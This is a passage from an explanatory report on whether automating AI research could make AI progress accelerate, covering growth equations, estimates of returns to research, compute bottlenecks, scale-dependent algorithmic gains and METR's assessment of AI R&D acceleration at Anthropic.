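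The limit on progress then depends on the checker instead of the learner. Companies can improve the checker too, but they need a way to tell which of two checkers is better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, identifies two main obstacles to reliable self-improvement: getting valid feedback and working out which part of the system to change.

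### Why programming advanced first

Programming looks hard for a machine, since one wrong character can break a whole program. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that this strictness is the reason AI learned it early. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, often identifies the exact line with a mistake, and useful pieces of code work in many different programs. Zhao ranks tasks by the quality of the feedback they give a learner:

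| Feedback | Example | What more data and computation bring |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explanations that no observation could tell apart | No progress |
| Adversarial | A ranking system that changes when people learn to exploit it | Unstable progress |
| Noisy | Recognising spam | Progress that depends on the amount of data |
| Indirect | Testing a program, which can reveal errors but not prove there are none | Progress without certainty |
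| Direct | Checking a formal proof | Predictable progress |

This ranking fits AI's record so far, including its poor results on long office projects. A manager may learn only months later whether a plan was good, and even then luck may explain the outcome.

Zhao goes further and argues that a task's feedback, rather than the model's size, limits progress. That seems too strong for tasks with noisy feedback. People learn management and medicine from noisy feedback, and an AI system with many users could collect far more of it than any one person. The feedback can also improve, as when mathematicians rewrite a proof in Lean so that a computer can check it. Simulators might similarly improve feedback in engineering, but a simulator of an unfamiliar material can only be as accurate as the measurements it is based on.

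*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes similar limits on its own method. When answers can't be checked directly, the quality of the judge and what people already know about the physical world limit how far the model can improve. The paper suggests that AI with a body could eventually collect its own evidence.

### Experiments that take time

The data-processing inequality does not imply that self-improving AI must be cut off from the world. An AI could read instruments, order experiments and learn from the results with no human help, though the results can be slow to arrive. Genewein and colleagues think that data from AI agents acting in simulations and in the real world may make up for a shortage of good training data.

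Suppose 1,000 theories could explain a disease, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Each result supplies at most one bit of information, so even a perfect experimenter may need ten experiments, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A careless experimenter who tests one theory at a time might need 999. In this example, intelligence could reduce the number of experiments about a hundredfold, but it could not eliminate the need for them.

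If each experiment takes a year, the perfect experimenter might need anywhere from one to ten years. The ten experiments take one year if they can all be planned in advance and run at the same time, but ten years if each choice of experiment depends on the previous result. In that case, even a million copies of the AI would not shorten the wait. Zenil and colleagues expect open-ended science to be harder for AI than games or proofs partly for this reason. A scientist often has to find out what to measure, and build the instrument, before running a useful test.

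Faster experiments are sometimes possible. For example, an early sign in the blood may predict whether a drug will prevent a disease ten years later. But researchers usually have to follow some patients for the full ten years before they can trust the sign.

Such a delay slows progress without setting a ceiling, as does the time it takes to build a chip factory. Only an experiment that is impossible to run could set one. Delays can still prevent the most extreme kind of acceleration, in which capability shoots up towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, which is impossible if every round has to wait for a year-long experiment.

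Research on AI software mostly avoids this problem because its experiments run on computers and depend more on computing power than on new information from the world. New chips, however, have to be manufactured and tested. A lack of new information is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine or materials than to expect self-improvement in software to stop below human level.

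## Growth equations that separate acceleration from stalling

A software loop can slow down even if it doesn't need to wait for information from the outside world, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists have long used an equation to work out whether more and better researchers can make up for this, and the same equation applies to AI researchers.

### How research effort becomes progress

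The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a model of economic growth. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is research labour, and the constant δ is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. Economists usually put λ below 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

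The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the rate of growth in percentage terms:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β = 1, the growth rate halves whenever A doubles. A team of fixed size that doubled efficiency in its first year would need two years for the second doubling, four for the third and 512 for the tenth. Steady growth therefore requires continually adding researchers. The ratio λ/β, often written r, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is 0.7 in this example.

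### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research. As software gets more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so research labour becomes L = C × A, where C is the computation available to run them. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now adds researchers but also uses up the easy ideas. When A doubles, the added researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ and the loss of easy ideas divides it by 2^β, so the net effect is to multiply it by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it needs no growth in chips or human researchers. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer, so fully automating AI research is not enough to make progress accelerate.

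Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 23% longer than the one before if λ − β is −0.3, and 19% less time if it is +0.3. The table's last column uses the earlier estimate that better software might provide ten doublings, or about three orders of magnitude.

| λ − β | Time for the tenth doubling | Three orders of magnitude | Six orders of magnitude | Ten orders of magnitude |
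|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 39 months | 15 years | 136 years | 2,200 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| +0.3 | 4 weeks | 28 months | 31 months | 32 months |

With λ − β at +0.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 32 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers treat the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before that point. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computational and physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

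The step L = C × A is the weakest part of the derivation. It fits improvements that let AI run on less compute, because the same compute can then run proportionally more copies. For improvements that make each copy more capable, Chan and colleagues get the same equation only by assuming that a system's value as a researcher rises in proportion to its training efficiency, an assumption they call questionable. The true relation could be weaker, or it could be stronger if one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

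### Slowing down without a ceiling

In the −0.3 row, progress becomes extremely slow but never stops. Efficiency grows roughly as time to the power 3.3, so it eventually passes any level. Diminishing returns alone therefore slow growth without creating a ceiling. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the equation's form. Each doubling reduces the growth rate by the same percentage, so the rate approaches zero without reaching it.

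A loop that needs 2,200 years effectively has a ceiling, but the table assumes that the number of chips stays fixed. If λ = 0.7 and β = 1, and the computation available to AI researchers grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually doubles λ/(β − λ), or about 2.3, times for every doubling of computation. Improving efficiency by ten orders of magnitude would then take a little over four orders of magnitude more computation. So even a loop that cannot accelerate by itself can greatly increase the benefit of each new chip.

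AI may also help pay for those chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output finances more research and research in one sector helps the others. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone does not.

To produce a ceiling, the equation needs another term. Ord suggests one like that in the logistic equation:

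dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

where f(A) is the growth that would occur without a ceiling and K is a large constant. At first f(A)² is tiny compared with K, so the extra term hardly matters. Growth stops when f(A) reaches K.

The ceiling on an accelerating loop would be even harder to detect early than the ceiling on logistic growth. If the loop in the +0.3 row has a ceiling six orders of magnitude above its starting point, then after growing by three orders of magnitude it is only about 0.01% slower than it would be without the ceiling. It is 5% slower at a tenth of the ceiling and 41% slower at half the ceiling, but it gets from a tenth to a half in about two weeks.

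Cunningham and colleagues give two possible causes of the ceiling. First, an algorithm may have little room left for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. Second, AI may improve only part of a process. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the computation. Even if AI makes one step a thousand times more efficient, the total falls by slightly less than half unless AI also improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining parts.

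### The time each round takes

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately produced better AI researchers. But a company has to develop an idea, test it and often train a new model before the next round of improvement can benefit. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. It ranges from seconds for rewriting the software around a model to decades for replacing the most advanced method of printing chips.

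If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a minute, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a limited time only if they shorten quickly enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would all be over within two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shorten towards zero, but their total length has no limit. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by some date only if the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite. A loop whose gains get smaller each round could still meet both conditions.

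A minimum generation time can greatly slow growth. If each round doubles efficiency and takes at least three months, efficiency can grow at most 16-fold a year. A gain of ten orders of magnitude would then take more than eight years, compared with 32 months in the table.

But progress can still accelerate with a minimum generation time, because the gains per round can grow. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. When r is above 1, the delay prevents infinite growth, but the number of orders of magnitude gained is eventually multiplied by about r during each delay. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4 (the +0.3 row), r is 1.75. With a three-month delay, the number of orders of magnitude could then grow about ninefold a year until some other limit intervened.

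Ord thinks it plausible that each round will produce roughly the same percentage gain. In one possible course he describes, growth is steady while people do the research and speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes steady again at a much faster rate, then levels off near a ceiling. This minimum generation time delays reaching the ceiling but does not lower it. It might give people more time to react, although Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

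Equipment can also limit how fast growth happens. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) works out when limits on a site's power supply, cooling, memory and data connections are enough to rule out runaway growth. Adding equipment would raise these limits.

### Tasks that only people can do

The standard equation treats all research labour as interchangeable, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

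Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or by getting more done per unit of computation on tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how well one task can replace another, with 0 meaning not at all.

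Even if AI did its own tasks instantly and for free, research would still have to wait for people to do the rest. If L people work on research and h is the share of tasks that only they can do, total research output cannot exceed

L × (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is also what those people would produce without AI. With σ = 0.5, research output can reach at most 100 times that level when people are still needed for 10% of the tasks, and 10,000 times when they are needed for 1%. With σ = 0, the limits are only 10 and 100 times.

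Suppose that as the general level of AI technology A rises, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η and the human-only share shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Tadepalli proves that progress keeps accelerating with fixed chips and staff only if both of these hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the earlier threshold, λ > β. It requires the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The capability condition requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough, and it is easier to meet when tasks can partly replace one another.

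If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, huge numbers of AI researchers end up waiting for a few people. If the share of tasks that only people can do stays at 1% and σ = 0.5, for example, research output levels off at 10,000 times what people could produce alone, and progress then slows as it does for a fixed team. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do a growing share of the tasks, but the same chips supply the same amount of labour, spread more thinly across those tasks.

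These are serious reasons why a loop might fail to accelerate, but they do not put a ceiling on progress, because even a fixed team keeps making some. The capability condition also matters only while people remain necessary. In Tadepalli's model, the human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the model does not cover full automation. It also leaves out experimental compute (the computation spent on testing research ideas) and any extra benefit from AI with better research judgement than the best people. Davidson and colleagues reach the compatible result that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

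### Algorithms that need more computation

A loop can also stall because better algorithms need more computation to be useful. Effective compute treats an improvement in algorithms as equally helpful at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative. If C now stands for capability and T for the computation used in training, the two versions are

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

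where min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. In the second version, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a company has to add computation before it can benefit from them.

Suppose T is fixed at 1,000. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 increases capability from 10,000 to a million in both versions. Raising A further, to a million, increases capability to a billion in the first version and has no effect in the second. With fixed computation, the second version therefore caps capability at T squared, and better software alone cannot exceed that limit. The limit appears without any added term like Ord's. More chips can raise it, and ten times as much computation allows a hundred times as much capability.

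As long as A stays below T, the two versions give the same results. A long record of progress during which companies kept adding computation could therefore fit both equally well, even though they predict opposite outcomes when T stops growing. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the same algorithms at different scales. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such research has settled that recent algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, which makes the simple product wrong. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains in large training runs and relatively small gains in small ones.

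This evidence is not enough to establish a ceiling. Companies have been adding computation quickly, so they had little reason to look for algorithms other than those that work well at large scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed chips might instead find methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. The T-squared ceiling is best treated as a warning against assuming that past software gains would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

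### How much the equation decides in advance

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population. As Li and colleagues recount, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but a month before that date the population was still finite. A growth equation can fit a very long record and still fail, because the same relation may not hold at levels nobody has yet observed.

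Models of self-improving AI have the same weakness. In the standard equation, a rising growth rate means that efficiency, A, will become infinite at a fixed date. Ord shows that this follows from using powers of A. If progress is instead proportional to A × log(A), the growth rate rises forever but A never becomes infinite. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would not show which kind of equation applies. Other measurements over a limited range could not show it either, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at every later level. For the same reason, Ord's saturating equation cannot be used to find the ceiling, K, and whoever uses the equation has to choose a value for it.

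The exponent λ also has to hold far outside the range where anyone has measured it. If λ is 0.7, a million times more researchers make progress about 16,000 times as fast. No research field has ever grown that much in a short time, and Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these models against growth rates of a few per cent a year. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, so beyond some point extra researchers may add almost nothing. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, under the usual approach, returns look high enough for an explosion if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. A limit on how much research can happen in parallel adds another parameter, so that comparison is no longer enough to infer an explosion.

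Even a correct forecast of A might not answer the question about AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow abilities, so AI could keep getting better at AI research while its progress in other work slowed, perhaps for lack of suitable data. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without leading to AGI, unless the improved AI researchers also found ways to learn the missing skills.

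The parameter values matter as much as the form of the equation. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. This leaves the threshold unchanged but turns the date of the explosion into a range, which becomes very wide close to the threshold. In the smooth version, with a first doubling of six months, growth reaches infinity after 32 months if λ − β is 0.3, after 24 years if it is 0.03 and after about 240 years if it is 0.003. If someone is sure that λ − β is positive but cannot rule out values arbitrarily close to zero, the average waiting time can be infinite, even though an explosion is certain in the model.

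## Measured returns to AI research and its dependence on computing power

These waiting times vary so much because they depend on how far the returns to research are above or below 1. Researchers have tried to measure these returns from the history of AI and other technologies. The main difficulty is that the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress.

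### Returns from two growth rates

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio follows from two growth rates. If efficiency has grown by the same percentage every year, the growing research effort must have exactly made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the standard equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

returns to research = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

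Suppose efficiency doubled every eight months while research effort doubled every twelve. Efficiency doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so the returns to effort are 1.5. If AI did all the research, each doubling of effort would yield more than enough extra AI labour for the next doubling, and progress would accelerate. But if effort is measured only by the number of people, and more chips also contributed to the gains, 1.5 overstates the returns to labour alone.

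Evidence from other industries suggests that ideas usually get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues documented this in 2020 for fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Stable growth in these industries has required more and more research effort, according to a summary of the result by Cunningham and colleagues.

Returns can be well above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending on chips. The figure for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 was about five. Both are probably somewhat too high, because factories also cut costs through experience and larger-scale production. Still, chip research produced large gains even as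 it became harder, so evidence that ideas get harder to find does not show that a self-improvement loop would stall.

History cannot show whether such returns would persist through a sudden expansion of the research workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that the automated research workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years of full automation, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

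### Estimates for software

For AI software, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI. Epoch measured how fast the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy fell between 2012 and 2022. It compared this with growth in the number of authors who published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of the returns was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated returns of 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models.

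| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solving satisfiability problems like the dinner puzzle | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is the median improvement of many kinds of algorithm on large problems (28% a year) divided by the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States (about 7% a year). The typical programmer does not invent algorithms, so job and degree growth may be a poor measure of research effort.

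Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Improvements after a model's main training might double the returns, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures do not capture. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing, which it would not do in a software loop on fixed chips. None of these adjustments is based on measurement, so the final range is largely judgement.

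The range is also wide enough to include almost any outcome. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast. A thousandfold gain then takes about three months if the returns are 2, ten months if they are 1 and 85 years if they are 0.5. Eth and Davidson put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at 30–60% if the supply of chips stopped growing and nobody deliberately slowed the research.

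Even a precise figure would describe only the present. A value of 1.5 today would mean that the loop can start to accelerate, but researchers could not tell from it whether one order of magnitude of improvement remains or ten.

### Efficiency and capability measured separately

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed 1, and he estimated the two separately. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns are the number of times the limit that human-only tasks place on research output doubles for the same increase in effort.

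The relevant measure of efficiency is the computation needed to run AI, not to train it. Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to falling prices for running open models, after removing the effect of better hardware. He compared the result with staff growth at leading AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by the logarithm of staff growth shows how much the result depends on the choice of evidence.

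| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation to train language models to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computation to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Only those language-model gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| **Tadepalli's weighted average** | **2.5-fold** | **1.07** |

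His 95% range for the efficiency returns is 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimated how research hours divide between short and long tasks, using 96 tasks on which METR had timed people. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computation.

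These inputs give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The central figure is somewhat high. When Tadepalli varied the inputs, the median was only 2.01, because two of them could plausibly be much lower than his baseline but not much higher. The estimate also relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Research projects that take months may be much harder to automate than this pattern suggests, especially since METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring.

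Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. The capability returns and the efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure is close to half mainly because the central estimate of the efficiency returns happens to be almost exactly 1.

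A small change in what counts as research effort brings that estimate below 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest also counting computation for experiments, which makes up about two-thirds of research spending and has been growing faster than staff. Research effort then grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8.

### How much more productive AI has to make research

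Cunningham and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They asked how much each improvement in AI has to speed up AI research for progress to sustain itself, and then compared that with the speed-up so far. They measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

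returns to research × growth in research effort per index point × index points per unit of growth in efficiency > 1

The calculation sets the returns to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. The last quantity is 6.5, the number of points a model gains when its training computation grows by a factor of about 2.7, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. For the product of the three quantities to reach about 1, each point has to add at least 15% to research effort (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1).

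Gaining one point requires roughly 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort when returns are 1. A model that is one point better has to supply this extra effort itself, or the next point will take longer than the last.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

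Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. AI also speeds up research less than it speeds up the engineers, because research needs computation as well as labour. A twofold gain in research productivity would come to only 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It falls to about 8% per point if returns are 1.9, the estimate for language models, and rises to 19% if they are 0.8. The reported gain would already exceed the lower threshold. Returns may also be lower now than the calculation assumes, because companies have begun to devote far more computation to AI coding agents, and research effort may therefore be growing more than threefold a year.

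An average over 16 points also does not show any recent change. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first eight points, it must have risen 2.7-fold over the other eight, or 13% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing. Their calculation dates from September, before METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period as a whole, but weak evidence about whether it is doing so now.

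### Whether labour can replace computation

Both calculations leave open how much a software loop could achieve by multiplying research labour while running experiments on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and in the development of OLMo 3, a family of open models.

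In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether more labour can make up for a fixed amount of computation. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so a company that could easily replace people with chips should have started using far more computation per employee.

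The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which computation per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation. If it is above 1, plentiful AI labour can largely make up for scarce computation. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computation limits research output, however much labour is added. At zero, research needs labour and computation in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra computation.

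Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, so on this evidence a shortage of chips would not stop a software loop. But the calculation assumes that a unit of computation is equally useful every year. If companies have to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones, each useful experiment needs more computation as those models grow. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

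The two results conflict because the price of computation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models take 100 times more of it to train, an experiment of fixed size costs a tenth of what it did, while a full-size one costs ten times more. In the first analysis, companies bought much more computation when its price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. In the second, they kept paying for frontier experiments even though the price of these rose faster than wages, as they would if labour could not replace them.

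Under the higher estimate, self-sustaining acceleration still requires only that λ exceed β. Under the lower estimate, it also requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Otherwise, progress would slow down as it does for a team of fixed size. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to estimate many of the wages. They also lacked figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI suggests that research used about nine times as much computation as final training. Their results would be unaffected if the true ratio were different but constant, but not if it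 changed over the years. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong in that case, because a constant ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

The higher estimate is not very secure either. It stayed well above 1 in most of the checks but fell to 0.89 when the price of computation was calculated differently. The lower estimate stayed near or below zero in every check but one, where it was 0.13.

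There is also direct evidence that small experiments can be informative. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts and end it as soon as the result is clear. But to remove the limit in Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to learn from small experiments would have to keep improving, so that each new generation of AI could learn from smaller experiments than the last.

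### Gains that grow with scale

Small experiments are least useful for methods whose advantages show only in large models. Such methods may account for most of the measured progress in algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible.

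Researchers trained a small transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so studies that test one invention at a time and multiply the results can greatly overstate progress. Including published estimates for better data and other untested improvements raised the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small to explain the overall gain in efficiency.

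Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large models, multiplies the gain by another 3.7. The improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by only 2.6 in total. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

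At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would bring over the same time.

The measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same modern type of transformer every year, each time with more computation. Compared with an LSTM trained with the same amount of computation, its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, but only because the company uses more computation each year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it is always about twice as efficient, so its measured progress is zero.

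The exact figures are uncertain because they come from very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, fewer than a ten-thousandth of the number in Llama 3.1. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to train transformers well at large scale than they have on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in trends 25% larger or smaller. The study covers inventions up to 2023 and leaves out later gains from training models to reason.

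If only the 2.6-fold gain counts, software efficiency grew by about 9% a year, and the returns to research were about 0.1, far too low for acceleration. That estimate is too pessimistic for a self-improvement loop on today's chips, because a gain that grows with scale does not disappear when computation stops growing. Replacing LSTMs with transformers at the fixed scale of 2023 would still have produced the full 352-fold gain, and a future invention could bring a similar jump at the scale of GPT-6 Astra.

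If computing power stopped growing, researchers would lose a source of new discoveries. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing power may have given researchers new, easy improvements to find, because nobody had yet looked for methods that work at that scale. Without further increases, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where they had already found the easiest improvements.

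Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies with ever more chips had little reason to look for small-scale methods. This is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. University researchers with few chips have long had good reason to look for such methods, and the gains at small scale still appear modest. However, Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested components that large models later adopted. They could have missed methods that help only small models, so their results do not show how much an AI could find by searching for them.

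### The most useful measurement

Better data on how fast efficiency is improving in the leading companies' models would most reduce the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by about a factor of ten.

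Companies could measure improvements in training methods by training models with older and newer methods at several scales and comparing how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. Outsiders cannot do this well because they lack reliable figures for the computation used since 2024 and cannot afford the largest runs. To estimate the returns to research, they would also need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

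That would still not settle whether labour can replace experiments, which Tadepalli's model does not cover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and comparing their progress. Using AI labour would make the trial cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

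Tests at several scales would also help settle the dispute about Gundlach and colleagues' results. If the methods of 2026 beat those of 2024 by as much at 10²⁴ FLOP as at 10²⁷, recent progress has not depended on growing computing power, and a self-improvement loop running on a fixed supply of chips could plausibly continue it. If nearly all of the advantage appears only at 10²⁷, much of that progress probably came from reaching a new scale and would be harder to repeat without more chips.

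## What happens when AI systems do AI research

Most evidence on returns to research comes from years when people did nearly all the research. AI now does enough AI research for outsiders to observe the effects directly, in AI companies' records and in trials where AI systems try to improve a training method by themselves.

### A year of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

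METR measured AI progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models the company had not released. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

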